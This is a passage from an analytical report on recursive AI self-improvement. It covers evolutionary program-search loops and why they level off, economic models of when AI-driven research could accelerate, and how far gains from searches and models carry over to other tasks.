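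Wang and colleagues then froze the trained models and used them for new searches. The models improved programs faster than the originals did, both on the problem they had trained on and on others. ThetaEvolve penalizes responses that contain no edit or merely copy an existing program, so part of what the models learned could be to waste fewer attempts. However, rewarding correct formatting alone did not produce the same improvement, so the models probably also learned something about editing good programs. All the problems were mathematical optimization tasks, and skill at one may be unusually useful on another.

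### Loops that rewrite the searcher

A loop can also keep the model's parameters fixed and improve the software around it, including the prompts, tools and memory that turn a language model into an agent. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes a well-known example. A Gödel machine is a theoretical program that changes its own code whenever it can prove that the change is an improvement. The Darwin Gödel Machine tests its changes on coding benchmarks instead of requiring a proof. It keeps an archive of coding agents and picks some as parents. Each parent edits its own code to produce a new agent, which may join the archive.

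Editing an agent is itself a coding task, so an agent that gets better at coding might also get better at improving agents. This is a direct route to compounding, but the agents can't change the rules that select parents and maintain the archive.

A high benchmark score also doesn't guarantee that an agent will have good descendants. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides the search by the productivity of an agent's whole line of descendants.

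EvoX changes the selection rule, the part that the Darwin Gödel Machine keeps fixed. It runs an ordinary evolutionary search for a set number of steps and measures how much the best score has risen. If the rise is too small, a language model writes a new rule for choosing parents and deciding what kind of edit to request. Liu, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *EvoX*, score each rule like this:

rule's score = rise in best score × log(1 + starting score) / √(number of steps)

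The logarithm gives more weight to progress from a high starting point, where progress is usually harder. Over the same number of steps, a rise from 30 to 32 counts about 13% more than a rise from 20 to 22. When EvoX adopts a new rule, it keeps all the programs found so far, so the search continues from where it was.

With 100 steps per task, EvoX scored 30.52 on a task about placing models on graphics processors, while the best of the other open systems scored 26.26. Its median score on 172 programming problems was 75.5 against 56.2. But its lead on transaction scheduling was only 0.4%, and in the larger tests by Oved and colleagues, its rank depended on the number of runs. Changing the rule seems to help most when a problem needs a different approach partway through. In the placement task, small edits to a method that picks the least busy processor soon stopped helping, and further progress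 required treating the task as a bin-packing problem.

EvoX's improvements are still one level short of a full loop, because the language model that writes the rules is never trained on them and people wrote the formula that scores them.

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026, concludes that a lot of apparent self-improvement by models is really improvement of the software around them, much of it ordinary engineering. It cites a comparison of 34 ways to spend extra compute on answers, in which the largest gain was 7.1 points and took about 20 times the compute. It also cites a test of reusable instructions for agents, in which instructions written by people raised success rates by 16.2 points, while those written by language models brought no measurable gain.

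### Why the loops level off

Chen and colleagues find that gains from training loops build up over several rounds and then stop, and that the loops normally collapse unless their designers work to prevent it. They don't report what share of published loops keep improving. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) states more strongly that current self-improvement "consistently saturates", often within a few rounds when a model only revises its own text.

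The most basic reason gains slow is that the evaluator's score may be capped. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) proves that if a quality score can't exceed 1, gains must eventually shrink towards zero. A system that starts at 0.4, for example, can gain at most 0.6 in total. This holds however capable the system becomes, so a flat curve on a capped score may only show that the test has become too easy. SOAR's slowdown came well before that point.

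An unreliable or missing evaluator can also limit a loop. A model trained on wrongly scored programs will learn the mistakes. Without an outside check, a model mostly rephrases what it already has. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment in which models criticized their own work for ten rounds, and the amount of new information per round fell by 55%. One outside check in the third round was enough to restart their progress. This helps explain why people mostly build such loops for tasks that are easier to check. *MetaRSI / RSI2* counts 55 closed loops, and 53 of them are in the three most easily checked of its five grades of task.

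A second cause is that the training itself reduces diversity. Making successful programs more likely makes all others less likely, including those that use approaches nobody has needed yet. Suppose 1% of a model's attempts use an unusual approach, and each round of training halves that share. In 6,000 attempts, the model would use the approach about 60 times before training and about four times after four rounds.

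Pourcel and colleagues measured the diversity of the programs SOAR wrote. On puzzles it had solved, the programs became steadily more alike. On unsolved puzzles, diversity fell after the first round and then held steady, perhaps because SOAR also trains on its failures. The researchers suspect that diversity was still too low for progress to continue. Other methods can do more damage. In one experiment that Chen and colleagues cite, a model's coding accuracy rose during reinforcement learning and then collapsed, sometimes almost to zero, even though the tests that scored its programs were reliable.

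Most loops also work on a fixed set of problems. Once a model can solve the easy ones, more examples of them teach it little, and it may still be unable to solve the hardest. With a single problem, progress can end quickly. In *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* (2026), a follow-up to TTT-Discover, the search matched the best published circle packing in the third of six rounds, which left almost no room for improvement in the last three.

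*Sage-Evolve-Preview* (2026) tries to keep the model improving by changing the problems. The system divides each gain by the amount of training data added, and when the result stays low for several rounds, it examines the model's errors in more detail. At later plateaus it moves to harder problems and then to related tasks. This could keep the loop going for longer, provided the system can still check the answers to the harder problems.

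The last limit is the base model. SOAR trains the original model afresh in every round on the data collected so far, so damage from one round of training doesn't carry over to the next, but no round starts with a stronger base. Switching to a stronger model can help more than running the loop. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 38.3% of the ARC test puzzles with one attempt per puzzle, while the 7B model reached 36.3% after all its SOAR training, with up to 6,000 attempts per puzzle.

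A loop that replaced its own base model would have to design, train and test the successor. Progress would accelerate only if the gain outweighed the growing difficulty of the next step. The nearest published attempt that Chen and colleagues found is A-Evolve-Training, which ran the later stages of training for a 30-billion-parameter model over four rounds and several weeks without human intervention. It chose the data, launched the training runs and decided which changes to keep. It also detected that its internal test score was rising while its external results were not, and stopped relying on that score. The final model scored 0.86 on a public leaderboard where the best human entry had 0.87. People had still chosen the objective, the base model and the range of changes the system could try.

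## When feedback is strong enough to accelerate progress

Self-improvement accelerates progress only if better models speed up research more than harder problems slow it down. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) turns this comparison into a testable condition. The paper models AI research as a whole, of which evolutionary search is a small part. Its rough figures suggest that feedback isn't yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration, though it seems to be getting stronger.

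### Research without AI

Their starting point is a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Let *A* be algorithmic efficiency, which measures how little training compute it takes to reach a given level of capability. If *A* doubles, the same capability takes half the compute. Let *L* be the amount of research labour. Then:

improvement in *A* per year = *L*^*λ* × *A*^*φ*

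Each exponent is an *elasticity*, the percentage change in an output caused by a 1% change in one input. If *λ* is 0.5, 1% more researchers produce about 0.5% more improvement, perhaps because some duplicate each other's work.

The exponent *φ* describes how past discoveries affect new ones. Past discoveries provide better tools, which raises *φ*, but they also leave fewer easy discoveries, which lowers it. If *φ* is below 1 and the team stays the same size, *A*'s percentage growth rate falls as *A* rises. Suppose *φ* is 0.5 and *A* has quadrupled. The team now adds twice as much per year, but to a base four times as large, so the growth rate has halved. If *λ* is 1, the team would have to double in size to restore the original rate.

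*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found that steady growth has required more and more research effort in industries from agriculture to semiconductors. Cunningham and colleagues report that historical studies of software and AI algorithms also put *φ* below 1. Better algorithms would therefore accelerate progress only if they also increased the amount of research.

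### Adding AI to the research

AI makes that possible. Better algorithms produce more capable models, and more capable models do more of the research. Efficiency now affects further improvement along two paths:

```
efficiency → improvement
efficiency → capability → improvement
```

The total effect is the sum of the effects along each path, and the effect along a path is the product of its elasticities. Suppose 1% more efficiency raises capability by 0.8%, and 1% more capability raises improvement by 0.5%. The path through capability then has an effect of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. If the direct path has an effect of 0.5, the total is 0.9.

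With researchers and compute held constant, growth slows if the total is below 1, stays steady at exactly 1, and accelerates above 1. Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1 − total) times as long as the one before. If the first takes a year, the later ones take:

| Total elasticity | 2nd doubling | 5th doubling | 10th doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 12.9 months | 15.8 months | 22.4 months |
| 1.0 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
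| 1.1 | 11.2 months | 9.1 months | 6.4 months |

At the second doubling, fading and accelerating growth are still less than two months apart.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) independently derived a similar threshold. It uses a ratio that compares how much an improvement raises later research productivity with how fast research gets harder. When the ratio is above 1, a small gain grows from one development cycle to the next. In this model, adding researchers or compute speeds up progress without changing the ratio, so fast progress isn't evidence of self-amplification.

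The length of a development cycle also limits how quickly gains can grow. If the ratio is 1.5 and a gain takes six months to lead to a better research model, a small lead can't double faster than about every ten months, however much research goes on in between.

### The 15% threshold

To apply their condition to real data, Cunningham and colleagues combine researchers, AI labour and compute for experiments into a single quantity, research effort. The condition then becomes:

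return to research × gain in research effort per unit of capability × gain in capability per unit of efficiency > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that efficiency triples every year. Staff numbers and compute for experiments have also roughly tripled every year, so the return is ln 3 / ln 3 = 1.

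Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), a single score per model that the research organisation Epoch AI combines from many benchmarks. A model's score rises by about 6.5 points for each 2.72-fold increase in training compute (one natural-log unit), or about 4.5 points for each doubling. They assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency has the same effect as doubling compute.

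The remaining factor must then exceed 1 / (1 × 6.5), or about 0.15, so each ECI point must add more than about 15% to research effort. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research more than about 15% more productive.

The actual gain seems to be smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. Studies at that time had not clearly found any *uplift*, the extra output of people who use AI compared with people who don't. In 2026, Anthropic's engineers estimated their own uplift at about fourfold. If productivity rose fourfold over those 16 points, it rose by about 9% per point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). That makes the loop a little over half as strong as it would have to be.

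### Why the 9% is probably too high

The fourfold uplift is self-reported, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely an overestimate. Technical workers in METR's survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times.

Even an accurate figure for engineers would overstate the effect on research effort, because research also needs compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of training models. If companies divide their spending efficiently, an input's share of the cost equals its elasticity. A fourfold uplift would then multiply total research effort by only 4^(1/3), or about 1.6. Over 16 points, that is a gain of 3% per point instead of 9%.

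Cunningham and colleagues also describe a method that starts with the models instead of the engineers. Older estimates of the trade-off between the quality and number of AI workers imply that one ECI point is worth roughly 15–30% more copies of the model. Multiplying this by the share of research spending that goes to running AI workers gives the effect on research effort. For the loop to reach the threshold, that share would have to be about half at the upper estimate and all of it at the lower one. Nobody outside the companies knows the actual share, but Cunningham and colleagues think it is still low compared with spending on pay and experiments.

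The 9% figure could be too low for the present because it is an average over 16 points, and coding agents became much more useful towards the end of that period. If the whole fourfold uplift had come in the last eight points, each of those would have added 19%, which is above the threshold. But with pay at a third of the cost, each would still have added only 6%. Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect per point to keep rising and don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

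### How fast algorithms improve

The 15% threshold also depends heavily on how fast algorithmic efficiency has grown. Cunningham and colleagues use a threefold yearly gain from a 2024 study of language models, but they also cite estimates of 3.5-fold and tenfold for all of model development, including the stages after initial training. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a central estimate of sixfold. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) could account for only a 2.1-fold gain.

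Only the 15% threshold in this table is Cunningham and colleagues' own result. The others are new calculations that apply their formula to each estimate and keep everything else unchanged.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Gain in research effort needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 times | 0.68 | 23% |
| 3 times | 1 | 15% |
| 3.5 times | 1.14 | 13% |
| 6 times | 1.63 | 9% |
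| 10 times | 2.10 | 7% |

With the tenfold estimate, the threshold falls below the 9% that the engineers' figures imply, and the same evidence would point to self-sustaining acceleration. The conclusion that feedback is too weak therefore depends on which estimate is used.

The estimates differ so much because nobody can observe algorithmic efficiency directly. Researchers infer it from the part of a model's capability that its training compute doesn't explain. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* uses this equation:

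capability = *k* × ln(training compute) + *b*

To find *k*, the study compares models of different sizes from the same family, which use the same methods. It then attributes the rise in *b* over time to better algorithms. Averaged over three families of Llama models, *k* is 0.168, and *b* rises by 0.297 a year. Efficiency therefore grows each year by a factor of e^(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6. But the Llama 3.1 family alone gives a factor of 20, and the full range is 1 to 50.

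By this method, the table also seems to exaggerate the uncertainty. If compute adds less to capability than researchers thought, algorithms account for more of the gains. A high estimate of algorithmic progress therefore tends to come with a low slope, and the two partly cancel out in the threshold. The estimated yearly gain from algorithms is 4 times using Llama 2 and 20 times using Llama 3.1, but these correspond to similar gains in capability at constant compute, 0.26 and 0.40 units a year.

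A tenfold yearly gain and a slope of 6.5 would mean that algorithms alone add 15 ECI points a year. That is almost the whole gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, so the gain, the slope, or both are probably too high. The true threshold is more likely to be near 15% than 7%, but there isn't enough data to determine it.

### Gains that need more compute

Much of the past progress in algorithms may have depended on growing compute. Gundlach and colleagues tested improvements to language models one at a time and found that most reduced the compute needed by less than half. Together, the improvements made training 7.9 times as efficient, compared with the 21.7 times expected from multiplying their separate gains. An earlier study had estimated a total gain of 22,000 times between 2012 and 2023.

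The largest improvement was the switch from LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one piece at a time, to transformers. Its benefit grew with the size of the training run. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated this trend to the typical training compute of notable models in 2023 and estimated a 352-fold gain. A better balance between model size and training data added a further 3.7-fold gain. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes made up 88% of the progress the researchers could explain.

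The extrapolation is long, because none of their own models had more than 29 million parameters. But if it is roughly right, research on a fixed amount of compute would miss most of the gains included in the historical estimates. Evolutionary search could also miss the most valuable ideas, because it relies on tests that use small models and little compute.

The measured rate of progress also depends on which algorithm is used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large transformers that use only some of their parameters for each token, which halves the compute they need at any size. Their advantage over ordinary transformers stays at 2 times, while their advantage over LSTMs grows by 63% a year even though nobody has invented anything new.

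Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with an extreme model in which capability equals the smaller of *A* and training compute, multiplied by training compute. If compute stays at 100, raising *A* from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising *A* further to 1,000 leaves capability at 10,000. But they note that growing compute may have led researchers to methods suited to large scales. If compute stopped growing, researchers or AI systems could look for methods that make better use of small training runs.

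### Whether experiments become the bottleneck

Even a huge number of AI researchers might achieve little without enough compute to test their ideas. Whitfill and Wu (2025) study this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* using the elasticity of substitution, *σ*, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If *σ* is above 1, extra thinking can replace experiments, for instance through better experimental design. If it is below 1, a lack of experiments eventually limits progress, however much thinking is added.

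For example, suppose labour and compute have equal weight and compute stays constant. The standard formula gives these increases in research effort:

| *σ* | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 1.98 times | 2 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 10 times | No limit |
| 2 | 4.3 times | 30 times | No limit |

If *σ* is 0.5, no number of AI researchers could more than double the research effort. In Whitfill and Wu's model, progress could then accelerate only if *φ* were above 1. But progress would then have accelerated even with a constant number of human researchers, which they consider implausible.

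Whitfill and Wu estimated *σ* from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. As compute became cheaper relative to pay, these companies used much more compute per employee. Taken at face value, this gives a *σ* of 2.58, so AI labour could replace compute quite easily. But the largest models also grew, so testing an idea at close to full size took more compute. When they counted the number of these near-full-size experiments instead of raw compute, *σ* was about zero, which means that extra labour without extra experiments would achieve nothing.

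We can't tell from the data which version is right, because there are only 27 observations and Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for OpenAI in 2024, in which experiments took 90% of research and development compute and final training runs took 10%. An error in the assumed ratio wouldn't affect the results if it were constant, but it could if it changed over time.

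The underlying disagreement is about how large an experiment has to be. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, argues that better algorithms reduce the compute that experiments and training runs need, so the same chips can support more of them. Whitfill and Wu's second version assumes that experiments must grow with the largest models. Under that assumption, an algorithm that makes both twice as efficient leaves the number of full-size experiments unchanged. Forethought's argument is stronger if small experiments reliably predict how large models behave, but the results on optimizers and transformers suggest that they often don't.

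Human work could be a bottleneck too. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion (2026)* distinguishes between cheaper AI labour and AI that can do more kinds of tasks. By Amdahl's law, if people must do 20% of the work, making the AI faster can never speed up research by more than a factor of five. An AI that cuts the human share to 10% raises the limit to a factor of ten.

### The case for acceleration

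Cunningham and colleagues' calibration describes AI that helps human researchers. Eth and Davidson consider AI that could do all AI software research. They argue that companies could soon run far more automated researchers than there are leading human ones, so progress would become much faster even before any further acceleration.

Full automation also makes the threshold easier to reach. In the simplest model, doubling algorithmic efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so research effort rises in proportion to efficiency. Progress then accelerates if the return to research exceeds 1. Epoch AI explains that the usual test is therefore whether algorithm quality has historically grown faster than the research inputs behind it. Eth and Davidson conclude that it probably has, measuring those inputs by the number of human researchers.

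Cunningham and colleagues' central figures give a return of exactly 1, so full automation would bring faster but steady doubling. A slightly higher return would be enough for acceleration, so the two papers are closer than their conclusions suggest. But the test assumes that extra AI researchers are as useful as the extra people and compute of the past. Epoch AI argues that limits on running research in parallel could delay an explosion, and a compute bottleneck could prevent it.

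In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) add feedback from the wider economy. Better AI raises output, and higher output pays for more research. Research in one sector can also make research in others more productive. In their simple simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5% of research elsewhere leads to infinite growth within six years. They find that bottlenecks don't change this result if automation spreads fast enough.

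The simulation starts by assuming full automation, so its six years are not a forecast. But some economic feedback already exists, because AI companies can use higher revenue to buy more chips. This feedback could accelerate progress even if better algorithms alone could not, but it depends on factories, power and land. Cunningham and colleagues note that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data center projects in the first three months of 2026.

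Research groups can also speed up one another's progress. Suppose, in Burtsev's model, that each of two laboratories gains 0.7 units of further improvement from every unit it makes and 0.4 from every unit the other makes. Neither would reach the threshold of 1 alone, but together they reach 1.1. Calibrating the model to a single company could therefore miss an acceleration across the field.

### What developers report about their own research

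AI companies have published figures suggesting that their models contribute more to research than before. According to figures that Cunningham and colleagues collected, Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic also compared its models' research decisions with those of human researchers. Its 2025 models did better half of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months.

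None of these figures measures progress in algorithms. Eight times as much code doesn't mean eight times as many discoveries, and a 100-fold increase can still be small if it starts from almost nothing. But the figures do show that research effort is growing quickly. If algorithmic progress doesn't speed up to match, the return to research is lower than 1.

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that it had found no sustained twofold acceleration due to AI. This finding is compatible with a fourfold uplift for engineers. If their work accounts for a third of research effort, the total uplift is only about 1.6-fold, and delays in testing and training could reduce it further.

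In published tests, models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on an optimization problem, but they rarely succeed at complex debugging. METR measured how much agents could speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model, for a given amount of money. Human contributors cost about $2,500 for each 1% of speedup. Agents found their first improvements much more cheaply, but progress almost stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending. The agents' results come from a single run, so they don't show where progress usually stalls, but they fit the record of self-improvement loops, which also tend to start well and level off.

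### How a growth spurt ends

Feedback can be strong enough to accelerate progress for a while and then weaken. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt and describe two ways it could end.

An improving component may approach its limit. If a kernel uses a chip at 50% efficiency, no search can make it more than twice as fast. AlphaEvolve cut Gemini's training time by 1% through kernel optimization. This work suits AI because tests are quick and reliable, but the remaining gains may be small.

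A component that AI can't improve may also come to take up most of the resources. Suppose training uses 50 units of compute on each of two processes, and AI keeps halving the compute that one of them needs. The total falls from 100 to 75, then to 62.5 and 56.25. Training becomes 33% more efficient in the first round, 20% in the next and 11% in the one after, even though the AI does equally well each time. Acceleration could resume only if AI started to improve the other process as well.

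Burtsev's model shows how a spurt might end when researchers exhaust a whole approach. Progress runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most that the approach can achieve, and in the model's standard setting, difficulty is 2 / (1 − progress). If feedback has a constant strength of 5, the ratio of feedback strength to difficulty is 2.5 at the start, 1.25 halfway, and 1 when progress reaches 0.6. After that, gains shrink from one cycle to the next. A major new idea could raise the limit and start another spurt.

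### Narrow and broad capabilities

AI research can accelerate without speeding up other work. Cunningham and colleagues separate the narrow capabilities that help to improve algorithms from the broad capabilities that people need for other work. The feedback loop can continue even if only the narrow capabilities feed back into research. AI systems could therefore keep getting better at optimizing code while improving slowly at work that depends on judgement or on data that companies don't have.

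For broad capabilities to accelerate too, better algorithms must keep improving them. Suppose a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency at first improves an AI system's skill at some other job by 0.5%, but later by only 0.1% because the system lacks examples of that job. Even if efficiency then grew three times as fast as before, the skill would improve at only 0.6 times its old rate.

Cunningham and colleagues consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term. It would probably cover software, games, mathematics and other tasks with quick, reliable tests. Its economic effects could be large but very uneven. The acceleration could still spread to other fields. For example, if a narrow system discovered how to make models learn from far fewer examples, the shortage of data in those fields would matter much less.

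## Whether a gain in one application carries over to others

A gain can spread from one application to another in three ways. People can apply the same search method to a new problem, reuse something a search has already found, or switch to a general model that has become better at many tasks. The search method is easy to apply to new problems, although somebody has to build a new evaluator each time. Its results are much harder to reuse. General models have improved in many areas at once, but at different speeds.

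### Using the same search on new problems

Google published AlphaEvolve's first results in May 2025, and they came from mathematics and Google's own computing. A year later, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve team listed uses in fields from genomics to advertising:

| Application | Reported result |
|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | 30% fewer errors in detecting genetic variants |
| Power grids | A network's share of workable solutions rose from 14% to over 88% |
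| Google's Spanner database | 20% less data written to storage for each request |
| Warehouse routes at FM Logistic | 10.4% more efficient, saving over 15,000 km a year |
| Training one of Klarna's largest models | Twice as fast |
| Schrödinger's models of forces between atoms | About four times as fast |
| Predicting the risk of natural disasters | 5% more accurate across 20 categories |

These figures come from Google and its customers. Google chose which successes to publish and didn't say how many searches failed, so the list shows that the method can work in many fields but not how often it does. Some of the results are also a long way from everyday use. For example, Google describes the power-grid work as showing potential in simulations.

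The applications share most of the software. According to Google Cloud's *Logical flow and architecture of the Cloud AlphaEvolve agent*, the service provides the language models, the database of programs and the component that writes the prompts. The customer must supply a description of the problem, a working program to start from and an evaluator, according to InfoQ's *AlphaEvolve Enters Google Cloud as an Agentic System for Algorithm Optimization* (2025). An evaluator that measures the distance of warehouse routes can't be used to count errors in DNA data.

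An improvement to the shared software can reach every customer at once, but it speeds up only part of each project. InfoQ (2026) reported that Klarna's search tested about 6,000 programs in three weeks. If preparing the evaluator had taken another 13 weeks, doubling the search speed would have shortened the whole project by only 9%, from 16 weeks to 14.5.

The release dates give a rough idea of how quickly the method spread. Google Cloud opened AlphaEvolve to selected customers in December 2025, seven months after publication (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria 2025), and to all customers in July 2026, 14 months after publication (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius 2026). Skilled programmers could start sooner because open-source versions such as OpenEvolve came out in 2025. The lag to general release rises to 31 months if we count from FunSearch, which *Nature* published in December 2023. These figures measure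 access to the tool and leave out delays inside firms. A single system's history also can't show whether such lags are getting shorter.

### Reusing what a search has found

People can also spread a gain by using the finished program in another application. Bin packing is the best-studied example. Items of different sizes arrive one at a time, and each has to go into a bin immediately. The goal is to use as few bins as possible. Best-fit, a standard human-designed rule, puts each item in the fullest bin that has room for it. The FunSearch team evolved several rules that beat best-fit on the kinds of problem they trained on.

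*Beyond the Hype* (Sim, Renau and Hart, 2025) tested five evolved bin-packing rules, three of them from FunSearch, on 6,064 problems from 12 datasets. One FunSearch rule had evolved on items whose sizes followed a particular bell-like curve. On new problems of that kind with 5,000 items, it used only 0.69% more bins than the theoretical minimum, compared with 4.14% for best-fit. Across the 12 datasets, the same rule used 113% more bins than the minimum, while best-fit used 5.85% more. Someone who switched from best-fit to the evolved rule because of its original results could have ended up using about twice as many bins.

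Sim and colleagues also tuned the numbers in the evolved rules, which changed the rules' overall results by 2.5% at most. They suggest that the rules are too specialized for tuning to help. But they tuned each rule on problems like the ones it had evolved on, so the experiment doesn't show whether tuning on more varied problems would have helped.

Herrmann and Pallez (2025), in *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem*, worked out why another FunSearch rule does well on the problems it was evolved for. In those problems, bins hold 150 units and items range from 20 to 100. The rule puts an item in a bin if that would leave at most 7 units free. If no bin fits that closely, it picks the first bin that would have more than 21 units left. Suppose an item of 50 arrives and one bin has 60 units free. Best-fit might put the item there, wasting the remaining 10 units because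 no item is smaller than 20. The evolved rule leaves that space for an item that fills it better.

On problems with 500 items, the rule uses about 2% fewer bins than best-fit. With fewer than 90 items, it does worse than best-fit on average, probably because too few items arrive to fill the bins it has left open. The rule would also make less sense if some items were as small as 5, since a gap of 10 would then be useful.

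This rule came second out of ten in the tests by Sim and colleagues. Many of their datasets had bins that held thousands of units, where gaps as small as 7 or 21 rarely matter. With such large bins, the evolved rule behaves almost like first-fit, an old rule that puts each item in the first bin with room. Its good ranking may therefore be due more to this similarity than to the successful transfer of anything FunSearch discovered.

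Herrmann and Pallez then designed a simpler rule with two adjustable parameters, and report that it performs better and works on a much broader range of problems. People had to understand the evolved rule before they could adapt its idea to other bins and items. Researchers still treat poor transfer as a problem. *MOSAIC* (2026), for example, cites the bin-packing results and evolves a set of specialist rules, along with new problems to test them on.

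Evolved programs can transfer better when the search trains on more varied problems. Gestrin and Seipp (2026), in *LLM-Evolved Domain-Independent Heuristics for Symbolic AI Planning*, used OpenEvolve to improve planning software, which looks for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal, such as delivering a set of packages. The evolved programs estimate how far each situation is from the goal, and the planner uses these estimates to choose which situation to explore next. The search trained on ten problems from each of ten domains, and the researchers tested the evolved programs on 720 problems from eight other domains.

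The best evolved program solved 368 of these problems, compared with 352 for the best of 19 programs designed by people. The lead is small, and Gestrin and Seipp chose this program from many runs by its test results, so luck may account for some of the lead. But even matching decades of expert work in unfamiliar domains is a much better result than the one in bin packing. The program with the highest training score solved only 306 problems, so a high training score was a poor guide to how well a program would transfer.

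These planning searches cost about $16 to $33 each on average in language-model fees, whereas a FunSearch experiment cost an estimated $800 to $1,400. If searches stay this cheap, poor transfer will matter less, because people can run a new search for each type of problem. They will still need an evaluator for each type.

### Changes to model architectures

Gains from new model architectures also often fail to carry over. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) rebuilt dozens of published changes to the transformer in the same software and trained each version on the same data. Most brought no meaningful improvement. The changes that helped were usually minor, needed more parameters or computing time, or had been developed in the same software.

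A change in architecture can improve results on one language task and make them much worse on another. The Evolved Transformer, one of the designs tested, came from an evolutionary search that started with the original transformer. It scored higher than the original on a set of language-understanding tasks (73.7 against 71.7) but much lower on summarizing articles (10.8 against 17.8). It was slightly worse at predicting text, with a loss of 1.863 against 1.838, and almost the same at translation.

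Narang and colleagues mostly kept the training settings fixed, which may have put some designs at a disadvantage. When they tried 25 sets of settings for one of the weaker designs, it improved but still didn't match the original transformer. This is some evidence that the settings didn't cause the weaker results, although it covers only one design.

The results were similar five years later. *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 newer changes on models with 1.2 billion parameters. Only two improvements remained convincing after a strict correction for the number of tests. One of the changes then failed to train in all three attempts at 3 billion parameters. The other raised average accuracy on 12 benchmarks from 48.3% to 49.2%. This study also used fixed settings, and the 19 changes weren't a random sample, so the exact success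 rate doesn't mean much.

Loss can also be a misleading score for evolutionary searches. One change to the attention step raised the loss by only 2.4%, which a search might accept in exchange for faster training, but it cut accuracy on the benchmarks by 16 percentage points.

Evolved kernels probably transfer even less well between chips. The best way to divide a large matrix into blocks depends on a chip's memory and processors, so the search may have to be repeated for a new chip.

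### One model for many tasks

Gains carry over more easily when applications share a general model. A company that uses a language model to write code, answer customers and summarize reports can replace it with a better one and may see gains in all three jobs. The size of those gains depends on how evenly the new model improves on the old one.

METR, an organization that measures AI capabilities, compares models by their *time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. The length is the time a skilled person would need. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated these horizons from published benchmark scores and, for driving, from reports by Tesla drivers:

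| Area | Time horizon in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, mathematics contests and science questions | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2–6 months |
| Operating a computer through its screen or a browser | 40–100 times shorter | Similar |
| Tesla's driving software | Not directly comparable | About 20 months |

Models have improved a lot since then, so the table is more useful for comparing areas than for judging current systems. METR found no area where growth was clearly slower than exponential. But different doubling times soon produce large gaps. In 20 months, a horizon that doubles every four months grows 32-fold, while one that doubles every 20 months only doubles.

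Models were about two years further behind in operating computers than in software and mathematics, though they were improving about as fast. One possible reason is that they often clicked in the wrong place. Mistakes of this kind appeared in more than 75% of the failures examined for one benchmark. A model can work out the right steps and still fail because of one weak skill, so better reasoning may help little until that skill improves too.

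The driving figure is the least reliable. It comes from surveys and tracking apps that record how far Tesla's software drives before a person takes over, and people may use the software mainly on easy roads. METR converted the distances into times by assuming speeds of 30 miles per hour in cities and 60 on highways. It then multiplied the average time between interventions by ln 2, or about 0.69, because a system that fails at random once an hour on average has an even chance of lasting about 42 minutes. METR thought Waymo was probably far ahead of Tesla, but Waymo hadn't published the data METR needed.

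Tesla's software is also a separate system from the language models in the other rows. Its slower progress suggests that driving is hard to improve, but doesn't show how much a better language model would help with it. Rapid progress in both coding and mathematics doesn't prove that one helped the other, because developers train models on both and more compute can improve both.

### Why benchmarks that rise together can mislead

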